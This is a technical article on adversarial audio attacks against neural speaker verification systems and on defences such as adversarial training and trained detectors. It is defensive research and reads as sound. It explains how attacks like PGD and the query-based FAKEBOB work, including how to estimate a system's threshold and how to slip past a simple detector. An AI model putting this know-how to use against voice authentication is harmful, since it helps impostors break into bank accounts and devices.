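# Defending speaker verification against adversarial audio when the attack method is unknown

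## How speaker verification decides and how adversarial audio changes the decision

Automatic speaker verification (ASV) decides whether the speaker in a recording is who they claim to be. Banks use it to authenticate customers, and phone makers use it to unlock devices. A user enrols by supplying a recording. When someone later speaks and claims to be that user, the system compares the new recording with the enrolled one and accepts or rejects the claim.

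Current systems use neural networks to compare recordings, and these networks, like those used for other tasks, are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a recording, often too faint for a listener to notice, that an attacker computes to reverse the system's decision, so that it accepts an impostor or rejects the true speaker. Many algorithms can compute these perturbations, and defenders rarely know which one they will face. A defence trained on examples from one algorithm may fail against another, so researchers build attack-agnostic defences, which use neither examples of attacks nor knowledge of the attack algorithm. How well these defences can work depends a good deal on what the defender does not know.

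### From waveform to decision

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, usually rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. At 16,000 samples per second, a common rate for speech, a four-second recording has 64,000 samples. Most systems cut the waveform into short overlapping frames and summarise how each frame's energy is spread across frequencies, rather than comparing the samples directly. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses 25-millisecond frames that start 10 milliseconds apart, with 24 numbers per frame, so four seconds of speech become a grid of about 400 by 24. The newer models in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) use 80 numbers per frame.

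A network then condenses the grid, however long it is, into a single vector of fixed length, the embedding. ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used model with 6.4 million parameters, produces 512 numbers. Training pushes embeddings of the same voice to point the same way and embeddings of different voices to point apart. Systems commonly rescale every embedding to length one and compare directions by the cosine of the angle between them, as Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*. For vectors of length one the cosine is just the dot product, and this is the verification score:

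$$s = \langle e_{\text{enrolled}},\, e_{\text{test}} \rangle, \qquad -1 \le s \le 1.$$

Some systems instead score with probabilistic linear discriminant analysis, a statistical model of how embeddings vary within and between speakers. Its scores have no fixed range. With either scoring method, the system accepts the claim if $s$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ and rejects it otherwise.

The choice of threshold $\tau$ trades one kind of error against another. Researchers test a system on trials, each of which pairs an enrolled recording with a test recording. The two recordings come from the same speaker in a target trial and from different speakers in a non-target trial. The false acceptance rate is the share of non-target trials that score $\tau$ or more, and the false rejection rate is the share of target trials that score less than $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ lowers the false acceptance rate and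 raises the false rejection rate. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. Operators who care more about one error than the other can minimise a detection cost function, which weights each error by how serious it is and by how often true speakers turn up.

On genuine (unattacked) audio, the EER is now very low. Bai and colleagues measured 1.25% for ECAPA-TDNN and 0.20% for the best of their four models on VoxCeleb1, a collection of speech from YouTube videos. These figures are averages over recordings that nobody chose with the model in mind, so a low EER does not limit how far a deliberate change to a recording can move its score.

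### What the attacker optimises

Write $S(x_e, x)$ for the score of a test recording $x$ against an enrolled recording $x_e$. Wu and colleagues state the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}\; k \cdot S(x_e,\, x + \delta),$$

with $k = 1$ for a non-target trial and $k = -1$ for a target trial. So the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises an impostor's score as far as possible, or lowers the true speaker's, while staying within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. The enrolled recording stays fixed, since the system stored it earlier.

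The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ defines how the size of a perturbation is measured. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the size is the largest change to any single sample, so every sample may change by up to $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, it is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an attacker can change a few samples a lot and leave the others alone. The permitted recordings form a "ball" around the original, which is a cube for $\ell_\infty$. If all $n$ samples change by $\epsilon$, the $\ell_2$ size is $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, which gives a rough conversion between the two norms. Bai and colleagues set limits of 30 for $\ell_\infty$ and 6,400 for $\ell_2$ without giving a unit. If the unit is one step of 16-bit audio, where full scale is 32,768, the first limit allows a change of about 0.0009 of full scale per sample. The second, spread evenly over 64,000 samples, allows about 25 steps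 per sample, so the two attacks are of similar size.

Papers also report the signal-to-noise ratio, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the speech power divided by the perturbation power. At 30 decibels, the speech has a thousand times the power of the perturbation.

All of these quantities only loosely approximate what a person would hear. In *Who is Real Bob?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people recruited online whether recordings were noisy. Participants heard noise in 10.7% of unmodified recordings, 20.2% of recordings attacked with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.002 (on the −1 to 1 scale) and 84.8% of those attacked with a budget of 0.1. Only some of the attacks in this literature can therefore fairly be called "imperceptible". Some attacks, such as audio that a generator makes from scratch, do not fit the formula.

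### Why small changes add up

Suppose the score behaves like a straight line near the recording. Its gradient $g$ then has one entry per sample, saying how much the score rises for each unit by which that sample rises. The best perturbation under an $\ell_\infty$ budget moves every sample by the full $\epsilon$, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. The total effect is

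$$\Delta s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |g_i|\,\epsilon = n \times \overline{|g|} \times \epsilon.$$

In a hypothetical recording with 64,000 samples and a mean absolute gradient of 0.01, changing each sample by 0.001 moves the score by 64,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.64, although each sample contributes only 0.00001 on average. An impostor who started at 0.10 now scores 0.74, above the threshold of 0.40.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each sample moves by 0.001 in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical net movement grows with the square root of the number of samples rather than with the number itself. With gradient entries of equal size, that gives about 0.0025, roughly 250 times less than the attack produces. A system can therefore tolerate a noisy line and still be fooled by a much quieter attack.

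The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. This has not held up well as a full explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption and found that an input and its adversarial version do not lie on the same linear piece of the network, and that the network bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. The 0.64 figure therefore does not predict how a real system behaves, because its cosine score has to level off below 1. The effect of dimension still holds, since many tiny changes chosen to push the score the same way can move it much further than the same amount of random noise.

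### The attack algorithms

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) follows the example above. The attacker computes the gradient once and sets $\delta = \epsilon \cdot k \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x S)$. The gradient may change along the step, so a single large step often changes the score less than the budget allows.

The basic iterative method (BIM), from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), takes many small steps instead. It recomputes the gradient after each step and clips any sample whose change exceeds the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalizes this to other norms by returning to the nearest point in the norm's ball after each step. PGD is the same as BIM under $\ell_\infty$ if it starts from the original recording, as it does in Bai and colleagues' work. The $\ell_2$ version uses the gradient's magnitudes as well as its signs, so it changes sensitive samples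 more than insensitive ones.

Repeated steps can fit the perturbation closely to the quirks of one model, which is a drawback if the attacker hopes to fool another. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) therefore keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps in the direction of the sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J}{\|\nabla_x J\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{t+1})\big),$$

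where $J$ is the attacker's objective, $\alpha$ the step size and $\mu$ the weight on the past. This is MI-FGSM. With $\mu = 0$ it is BIM again.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes one entry of the input at a time. At each step it changes the entry with the largest absolute gradient, and it drops an entry from the search once that entry reaches its limit. Wu and colleagues ran it for 300 steps on the acoustic features, so it changed at most 300 of the about 9,600 entries that describe four seconds of speech. Each entry could change by up to 2.0, compared with 0.3 for FGSM on one of the same systems. Because JSMA makes a few large changes rather than many small ones, a defence designed for faint, evenly spread noise may not catch it.

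Their EERs, in per cent, for two embedding networks (the x-vector and the r-vector) were as follows:

| System | No attack | FGSM | BIM | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x-vector | 5.93 | 66.83 | 72.59 | 56.04 |
| r-vector | 8.39 | 57.08 | 65.89 | 79.41 |

An EER above 50% means that true speakers now tend to score lower than impostors. JSMA is the weakest attack on one system and the strongest on the other, though this reversal may be partly because Wu and colleagues doubled the FGSM and BIM budgets for the x-vector system. All of these attacks altered the features and not the waveform, so an attacker who can only submit audio would still have to find a waveform that yields those features.

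When Bai and colleagues attacked waveforms with MI-FGSM, the EER of ECAPA-TDNN rose from 1.25% to 12.90% after five steps, 26.70% after ten, 69.35% after 50 and 81.20% after 200. The signal-to-noise ratio stayed above 30 decibels throughout. Part of the increase comes from larger perturbations rather than more careful optimisation. Each step changes a sample by at most 1, so a five-step attack with a budget of 30 can use at most a sixth of that budget.

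All of the attacks so far need the model's gradient. FAKEBOB, the attack that Chen and colleagues introduced, needs only scores and decisions. For verification it minimises

$$f(x) = \max\{\theta - S(x),\, -\kappa\},$$

where $\theta$ is the attacker's estimate of the threshold and $\kappa$ a safety margin. Once the score clears the threshold by $\kappa$, there is nothing more to gain. To estimate the gradient, FAKEBOB adds 50 faint random noise patterns to the current recording, submits all 50 versions, and averages the patterns with each one weighted by the loss it produced. Then it takes a BIM step. To find the threshold, it starts from a rejected recording and pushes the score up in increments until the system accepts. The score at that moment is the estimate, and in tests on one system it came within about 0.03 of the true value.

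With a perturbation budget of 0.002, FAKEBOB succeeded in 99% of attempts against two open-source verification systems. It took an average of 84 steps (4,200 queries) on one and 39 steps (1,950 queries) on the other. Hwang and colleagues give a higher figure of 10,000 queries or more, though Chen and colleagues did find that the attack needs more queries as the perturbation budget shrinks. Bai and colleagues measured 76.60% success within 150 steps on ECAPA-TDNN. Hwang and colleagues point out that cloud services often send scores to the client even when the user sees only a yes or a no, which makes the scores easier to obtain.

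An attacker who can't see the system's scores can compute the perturbation on a substitute model, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the target. How often it does depends heavily on how similar the two models are. Chen and colleagues tested this on identification, where a system must pick the speaker from an enrolled group or reject the voice. Attacks computed on one model succeeded every time against versions of it that differed in a single parameter, but only 5% of the time against a model of a different design. These attacks needed a budget of 0.05, 25 times that of the direct attack.

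### Three things a defender may not know

"Unknown attack" can mean at least three different things, and a defence may cope with one and fail on another.

The first unknown is the attack algorithm. A detector trained on FGSM examples may face JSMA examples instead. *The defender's perspective on automatic speaker verification* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) divides detectors into attack-dependent ones, which train on adversarial examples, and attack-independent ones, which check for properties that genuine audio has and adversarial audio lacks.

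Second, an attack's settings (the norm, the budget, the number of steps and the surrogate model) can matter as much as its algorithm. BIM with a tiny budget is a very different attack from BIM with a large one, whereas BIM and PGD under $\ell_\infty$ can be the same attack. A defence that passes a test on an "unseen" algorithm may therefore not have been tested on anything very new. In *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020), Das, Tian and colleagues warn that defences that learn to resist a particular attack may weaken as soon as the attacker changes its settings.

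Third, the defender may not know whether the attacker knows about the defence. This is separate from the attacker's access to the verification model, which Das and colleagues classify as white-box (full knowledge), grey-box (partial knowledge, for instance of the features) or black-box (outputs only). An attacker may have every parameter of the verification model without knowing that a filter processes the audio first. An attacker who knows about the filter may compute the perturbation through the filter and the model together, which makes the attack adaptive.

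An attacker may know about the defense even when the defender doesn't know the attack algorithm. Bai and colleagues ran the same 50-step MI-FGSM attack twice, with the same budget, against an ECAPA-TDNN model that had a little random noise added to every input as a defense. The EER was 3.80% when the attacker ignored the noise and 41.60% when the attacker took it into account.

Wu and colleagues (2021) consider the unaware attacker the most practical case, arguing that real attackers cannot see inside the model, let alone the defence. This is reasonable for transfer attacks but less convincing for query attacks, because a deployed system returns the score computed after the defence is applied. An attacker who runs FAKEBOB against such a system therefore optimises against the defence without knowing it exists.

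### How to measure the damage and the defence

Computing the EER on adversarial trials requires choosing a new threshold to suit those trials, which a deployed system cannot do. Wu and colleagues instead fix the threshold where the two error rates are equal on genuine audio, then count errors on adversarial trials at that threshold. Perturbed non-target trials give the false acceptance rate under attack, and perturbed target trials give the false rejection rate under attack. For the r-vector system under BIM, these rates were 72.30% and 64.29%, compared with 8.87% for both on genuine audio. When every attempt is an impersonation, papers often report the false acceptance rate under attack as the attack success rate.

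Purification processes every input before scoring to remove the effect of any perturbation, so it also alters genuine recordings. Evaluating a purifier therefore requires both its error rates under attack and its EER on genuine audio, and lowering the first tends to raise the second. The best purifier in the 2021 paper cut false acceptance under attack from 72.30% to 20.82% but raised the EER on genuine audio from 8.87% to 14.59%.

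Whether that is a good bargain depends on how common attacks are. The joint rates answer this by pooling adversarial and genuine trials. If a fraction $q$ of the non-target trials are adversarial, the joint false acceptance rate is

$$q \cdot \text{FAR}_{\text{attack}} + (1-q)\cdot \text{FAR}_{\text{genuine}}.$$

At $q = 0.5$, the mix that Wu and colleagues mostly use, the purifier lowers the joint rate from about 41% to about 18%. At $q = 0.01$, it raises the rate from 9.5% to 14.7%. The rates with and without the purifier are equal when one non-target trial in ten is an attack, and few services can expect that high a share of attacks. Wu and colleagues found a similar break-even point for false rejections, at about eight genuine trials per adversarial trial. The calculation weights all false acceptances equally, although a bank would surely pay more to stop a deliberate break-in than a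 chance confusion of two voices.

A detector tries to tell whether someone has tampered with a recording, and does not change the recording itself. The detection EER is the error rate at the setting where the share of adversarial recordings the detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it flags. It is useful for comparing detectors, but finding that setting requires adversarial examples, which a defender who does not know the attack does not have. A more realistic practice, which Bai and colleagues follow, is to set the detector using only genuine audio so that it flags, say, 1% of that audio, and then report how many attacks it catches.

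Joint rates are calculated differently for detectors than for purifiers. When an attacker perturbs the true speaker's recording, a purifier should repair it so that the system accepts the speaker, but a detector should reject it. Wu and colleagues therefore count these trials among those the system should reject when they evaluate a detector. For the same undefended r-vector system under the same BIM attack, the joint false rejection rate is 36.58% when trials are counted as for a purifier and 8.87% when they are counted as for a detector.

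## Adversarial training and its dependence on the attacks used in training

Adversarial training aims to reduce a network's errors on perturbed recordings by training it on such recordings, labelled with the right speaker. Because this changes the verification model itself, a defender can still put a filter or a detector in front of the retrained model, as Wu, Kang and colleagues note in their overview.

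Adversarial training uses perturbed recordings, which have to be generated with some attack algorithm. Wu and colleagues (2021) therefore object that it requires knowledge of the attack, which a system designer will not have. They did not test this, since they compared their own defence only with simple filters. Other researchers' experiments support a narrower objection, that the defender has to guess roughly the kind and size of the perturbation but can be wrong about the algorithm.

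### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small over recordings $x$ with speaker labels $y$. The loss $L$ is usually the cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the right speaker a high probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each example with the worst loss that any permitted perturbation can cause:

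$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted perturbations, for instance every $\delta$ whose $\ell_\infty$ norm is at most $\epsilon$. The attacker chooses $\delta$ to maximize the loss, and the defender trains the network to minimize that maximum. No attack algorithm appears in the formula. If training brought the inner maximum close to zero for some recording, no perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$, whatever algorithm produced it, could change the network's answer.

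Nobody can compute the inner maximum efficiently for a typical network, so training uses the perturbation that some attack finds. The loss at that perturbation is only a lower bound on the true maximum, as *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) points out. Training can therefore reduce the loss on the perturbations that the attack finds while worse ones remain.

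Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training*, describe one training step for speech. They take a batch of recordings, start from a point within $\epsilon = 0.002$ of each, and run ten PGD steps of 0.0004 to raise the loss. They then add the loss on the original recordings to the loss on the perturbed ones and update the parameters once to reduce the sum. The attack on the next batch targets the updated network, so the adversarial examples change with the model, unlike a fixed set generated in advance.

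In practice, adversarial training approximates the inner maximum using one attack algorithm, one norm and one perturbation budget. Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, also tested training on random noise of the same size, which requires no knowledge of attacks. Accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack stayed at zero, and accuracy under FGSM fell from 25% to 17%.

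### A different algorithm within the same norm

Most of the speaker experiments date from 2019 to 2022. Pal and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, to identify which of 251 speakers was talking. They held out a tenth of each speaker's recordings for testing. All attacks were white-box and perturbed the waveform within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.002, giving a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 decibels. An attack succeeded if the network predicted any wrong speaker.

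Besides FGSM and PGD, they used two other attacks. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack raises the output for the most likely wrong speaker relative to the output for the right one. Feature scattering ignores speaker labels and pushes the network's outputs for a whole batch of altered recordings away from its outputs for the originals. Their own "hybrid" training attack combines the cross-entropy, CW and feature-scattering objectives. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The training attacks used 10 steps, except FGSM, which used one, and the attacks in the last three tests used 40.

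| Attack used in training | Genuine audio | FGSM | PGD | CW | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55 | 6.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FGSM | 97.64 | 57.04 | 9.59 | 12.37 | 77.50 |
| PGD | 97.30 | 88.78 | 75.55 | 75.34 | 96.35 |
| Feature scattering | 96.12 | 82.85 | 53.19 | 32.54 | 96.47 |
| Hybrid | 97.68 | 90.06 | 78.84 | 78.52 | 96.67 |

Adversarial training looks best in the PGD row. The model trained on PGD resisted FGSM far better than the model trained on FGSM, and resisted feature scattering about as well as the model trained on feature scattering. Robustness carries over much less well from a weak training attack to a strong test attack. The feature-scattering model was 96.47% accurate under its own attack but only 32.54% accurate under CW.

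Mądry and colleagues offer a reason why training against PGD should also protect against other attacks. They ran PGD on image classifiers from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. For each image, the runs ended at widely separated perturbations with nearly the same loss and no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find perturbations with much higher loss within the same size limit, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all gradient-based attacks.

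For speech, some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks, because the CW attack in the table is PGD with a different loss. Better evidence comes from attacks that work without the model's gradients, the kind an outsider could run against a deployed service. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, trained a similar network on ten-step PGD and then attacked it with FAKEBOB, which estimates gradients from scores, and with SirenAttack, which searches with a swarm of candidate perturbations. Accuracy was 85.63% under FAKEBOB and 86.73% under SirenAttack, compared with less than 0.4% for the undefended network.

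Accuracy varies more between studies than the ranking does. Jati and colleagues used the same data, network design, training attack and budget as Pal and colleagues, yet their PGD-trained model was only 43% accurate under 100-step PGD. The number of attack steps can't explain the gap, since the model's accuracy was already down to about 48% at ten steps. Jati and colleagues trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data), while Pal and colleagues trained for 200 and used a different optimiser. Training length probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and got 53.83%.

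That last figure was also too high. Reducing the attack's step size from a fifth of the budget to a fortieth cut accuracy to 47.0% on a sample of 1,000 recordings. An attacker can therefore lower accuracy by several percentage points by tuning one setting of the same algorithm.

Even so, a defender who trains on PGD doesn't need to know which algorithm the attacker will run, provided the attack stays within the same norm and perturbation budget. The strict form of the 2021 objection therefore fails. It applied better to the speaker verification defenses of the time, which trained on weaker attacks such as FGSM.

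### A larger budget or another norm

An attacker can exceed the perturbation budget used in training. Pal and colleagues tested budgets up to 0.01, five times the training value, and accuracy approached zero as the budget grew. The training value of 0.002 is also quite strict. Most people in the FAKEBOB listening test heard no noise at that budget, so an attacker could exceed it somewhat before most listeners noticed. If the recording goes straight to an automated service, there may be no listener at all. Training with a larger budget is possible in principle, but it is harder because the network has to give the same answer over a larger region around every recording.

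Changing the norm changes the shape of the region of permitted perturbations. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.002 and 64,000 samples, the largest permitted perturbation has an $\ell_2$ size of $0.002 \times \sqrt{64{,}000} \approx 0.5$. A perturbation of the same $\ell_2$ size could instead change a single sample by 0.5, or a few hundred samples by 0.02 or 0.03 each. Training within the $\ell_\infty$ budget includes neither of these, because both change individual samples by more than 0.002.

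Jati and colleagues found that PGD training raised accuracy under the $\ell_2$ version of the CW attack only from zero to 9%, and they suggest that the change of norm is the reason. But low accuracy is to be expected from almost any model, because this attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, with no fixed limit on its size. The size of the perturbation needed is more informative. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that the $\ell_2$ attack always succeeded against their PGD-trained model, but the training lowered the average signal-to-noise ratio from 55.87 to 36.96 decibels, so the perturbation needed nearly nine times the amplitude. Some robustness therefore carried over, but not enough, because the perturbation was still about 6 decibels quieter than a typical PGD perturbation at the training budget.

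Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that training on several norms can't work in some tasks. In their example, a classifier must recover a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, from one strong clue and $d$ weak ones. The strong clue $x_0$ equals $y$ most of the time. Each weak clue is $y\eta$ plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is tiny.

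With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.02$, the weak clues add up to about $+200$ or $-200$, give or take 100, so the sign of their sum is right about 98% of the time. An $\ell_\infty$ attack that shifts every number by 0.04 can't flip $x_0$, but it moves the sum by 400, enough to turn $+200$ into $-200$, so it defeats a classifier that relies on the sum. An $\ell_1$ attack with a budget of 2 limits the sum of all the absolute changes to 2. It moves the sum of the clues by at most 2, but it can turn $x_0$ from $+1$ to $-1$ and so defeat a classifier that relies on $x_0$. The theorem is that no classifier for this task does better, averaged over both attacks, than one that always answers $+1$.

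Real data are richer than this, and the conflict is milder in practice. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, Tramèr and Boneh's $\ell_\infty$-trained network classified 71.0% of images correctly under $\ell_\infty$ attack, but 16.4% when the attacker could choose between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ for each image. Training on whichever attack was stronger for each image raised the 16.4% to 61.1%. If the norms did not conflict at all, 66.2% would have been possible.

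Their results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were much worse. A network trained on perturbations in three norms at once reached only about 50% accuracy, partly because it had learned to mask its gradients, which made the gradient-based attacks used in training fail while attacks that do not use gradients still succeeded. An attacker can also combine different kinds of perturbation. On CIFAR10, a network trained on both $\ell_\infty$ noise and small rotations and shifts got 65.7% right when the attacker had to choose one kind, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

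These results are for images. Pal and colleagues left tests under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ to future work, so it is still unclear how strong the conflict is for speech.

### Attacks through features, signal processing or another model

Jati and colleagues attacked the waveform, computing gradients back through the feature extraction, whereas earlier work mostly perturbed the acoustic features. Feature extraction is not linear, and a small change in the audio can produce a large change in the features, so a limit on the size of one is a poor guide to the size of the other. A model trained on small feature changes may therefore be exposed to much larger ones in a waveform attack.

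Robustness transferred least to Kenansville, an attack that alters speech by signal processing and needs only the system's decisions. Chen, Zhao and colleagues measured 0.03% accuracy under this attack both before and after PGD training. Adding Kenansville examples to the training set did not raise accuracy under the attack, and it significantly lowered accuracy on genuine audio. They suggest this is because Kenansville stops as soon as the decision changes, which leaves its examples just past the decision boundary, where the loss is modest. Such examples poorly approximate the inner maximum. If they are right, adversarial training can fail even when the attack is known in advance.

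A change of surrogate model is much less of a problem for adversarially trained models. Jati and colleagues computed PGD perturbations on a large undefended network and applied them to a small undefended one, whose accuracy fell from 98% to 8%. But when Pal and colleagues transferred 40-step PGD perturbations from an undefended model to their PGD-trained model, its accuracy was 97.30%, the same as on genuine audio. Perturbations from another adversarially trained model lowered it only to 96.47%. A surrogate with a quite different design would be a harder test, but the perturbation would still have to fit inside the region on which the target was trained. *Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) reports that trained detectors also handle new surrogates better than new algorithms.

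### Training on known speakers, verifying unknown ones

All the accuracies so far are for identification among speakers the network knew from training, which is a different task from verification. A verification network usually learns by classifying its training speakers, and developers then discard the classification layer and compare embeddings. The attacks used in adversarial training are designed to make the network mistake one training speaker for another, whereas an attacker on the deployed system tries to raise the similarity between the embeddings of two people the network has never heard.

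Robustness would carry over if training kept the embedding itself nearly still. For embeddings of length one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|S(x_e, x+\delta) - S(x_e, x)| \;\le\; \|e(x+\delta) - e(x)\|_2,$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of $x$. An impostor who scores 0.10 against a threshold of 0.40 can't get in if no permitted perturbation moves the embedding by 0.30 or more, whoever is enrolled. But the classification loss does not limit this movement directly. Suppose a perturbation lowers the probability of the right training speaker from 0.99 to 0.90. The network still names the right person and the loss barely changes, yet the embedding may have moved far enough towards a stranger's to cross the threshold. The 251 training speakers constrain only the directions that help to tell them apart.

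Chen, Zhao and colleagues expected similar results for verification, citing earlier experiments in which the same attacks worked on both tasks. This finding is not evidence that a defence learned on one task protects the other.

Fewer studies test adversarial training directly on verification. The earliest covered here, *Adversarial Regularization for End-to-End Robust Speaker Verification* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2019), trained an end-to-end system, in which one network learns the whole verification task. It used TIMIT, a small collection of read English, and added adversarial examples to the training loss in two ways. One used FGSM, and the other, local distributional smoothness, penalizes the network if a small change to the input shifts its output probabilities.

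On adversarial test recordings, the EER fell by a relative 30.11% with FGSM and 22.12% with smoothness. A 30.11% cut would take an EER of 20% to about 14%, which is useful but still leaves many errors. On genuine recordings, the EER also fell, by 18.89% with FGSM and 5.54% with smoothness. Later studies with stronger training attacks found the opposite, so the 2019 gain may have come from weak perturbations that acted as extra training data for a small collection.

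*Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System* (2024) tested adversarial training on text-to-speech systems that imitate a voice from a short sample by computing its speaker embedding. Attacking that embedding is close to attacking verification, because the aim is to make one person's recording match another's. On one undefended model, the perturbed recordings reached a cosine similarity of more than 0.93 with the target's speech. Adversarial training on PGD stopped 98.44% of attacks by a weaker algorithm based on the Adam optimiser, but training on the weaker algorithm gave much less protection against PGD. Robustness to strong attacks therefore seems to carry over to weaker ones for embeddings of unfamiliar voices, as it does in speaker identification.

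### The price in accuracy and retraining

In the same 2024 experiments, adversarial training made the system less accurate on genuine audio. On the standard VoxCeleb1 test list, the EER rose from 0.957% to 2.35% after training on the weaker attack and to 4.626% after training on PGD. With each system's threshold set at its EER, the PGD-trained system would wrongly accept about 463 of 10,000 ordinary impostor trials, compared with about 96 without adversarial training.

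The losses in the identification studies look smaller because the studies report accuracy rather than error. With PGD training, accuracy on genuine audio fell from 99.55% to 97.30% in Pal and colleagues' study and from 99.06% to 95.67% in Chen, Zhao and colleagues' study. The error rate therefore rose sixfold in the first study and nearly fivefold in the second, much like the change in EER. Better training can reduce the loss a little. Training with the hybrid attack gave higher accuracy than training with PGD on both genuine and attacked audio, and Chen, Zhao and colleagues recovered some of the loss by also compressing the acoustic features.

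PGD training is also slow. Each of the ten attack steps requires a forward and a backward pass through the network before the parameters are updated once, so training takes roughly ten times as much computation as standard training, or more. Limited computation kept Jati and colleagues to ten steps, even for a network of 219,000 parameters, and ECAPA-TDNN has about 30 times as many. Tramèr and Boneh point out that the computation also grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types, so training against three norms takes about three times as much as training against one.

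Adversarial training may work better on larger networks. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify unmodified images, which suggests that results from the small speaker networks of 2020 understate what adversarial training can achieve. But size and accuracy alone do not make a network robust. The most accurate undefended model that Bai and colleagues tested in 2026 had an EER of 79.40% under 200 steps of MI-FGSM.

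Retraining a deployed model also changes the embedding of every voice, so the stored embeddings of enrolled customers no longer match new recordings. Each time the operator retrains the model to cover a new kind of perturbation, it must recompute the stored embeddings from saved audio or ask every customer to enrol again.

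## Detectors trained on examples of known attacks

A separate detector does not change the verification model, so an operator can add or replace it without recomputing any embeddings. The most direct way to build one is to generate adversarial recordings with known algorithms, mix them with genuine recordings and train a classifier to distinguish them. Such detectors make almost no errors on the attacks used in training, but on other attacks their accuracy ranges from nearly as high to no better than chance.

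### What the classifier learns

The classifier outputs a probability $p(x)$ that recording $x$ is adversarial. Training minimises the cross-entropy over $N$ examples,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[z_i \log p(x_i) + (1-z_i)\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for an adversarial recording and 0 for a genuine one. Any feature that separates the two groups in the training set lowers this loss. If every adversarial example comes from BIM, the traces of BIM are enough to bring the loss close to zero, and the network has no reason to look for anything that BIM shares with other attacks.

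In *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems*, Chen (2022) describes one such trace. FAKEBOB's perturbation resembles white noise spread evenly over the recording. Speech hides it, but in the pauses it is louder than the original signal, especially at high frequencies. In one example, the minimum energy above 7 kHz in any frame was $7.7 \times 10^{-6}$ in the original recording and $1.9 \times 10^{-3}$ in the attacked version, about 250 times as much. A threshold on this minimum caught all but one of 1,872 FAKEBOB recordings made against one type of system, and flagged none of 120 genuine test recordings. But an attacker can restore the minimum to its original value by leaving a single 32-millisecond pause untouched. Chen chose this trace by hand, whereas a trained network finds its own, which is hard to identify.

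### From one algorithm to another

Li, Li and colleagues tested how far a trained detector generalises in *Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification*. They used BIM and JSMA to attack the x-vector and r-vector networks and the older i-vector system, which models speech statistically. They made the adversarial examples from the test part of VoxCeleb1, which has 4,874 recordings of 40 speakers. Each attack setting had about 4,500 adversarial examples and as many genuine recordings. They trained the detector on 30 of the speakers and tested it on the other ten, so it could not succeed by remembering voices.

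Their detector is modelled on VGG, an image-recognition network built from small filters. Four convolutional layers pick up local patterns in the acoustic features. A pooling layer then computes the mean and standard deviation of those patterns over the whole recording, and further layers turn these statistics into a decision. The attacks perturbed the same features the detector takes as input, which probably makes them easier to detect than attacks on the waveform.

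The results for attacks on the x-vector system were as follows, in per cent:

| Attack in training | Attack in test | Accuracy | Detection EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | BIM | 99.83 | 0.18 |
| BIM | JSMA | 48.61 | 50.55 |
| JSMA | JSMA | 99.44 | 0.46 |
| JSMA | BIM | 57.73 | 10.15 |
| Both | BIM | 99.48 | 0.46 |
| Both | JSMA | 99.09 | 0.92 |

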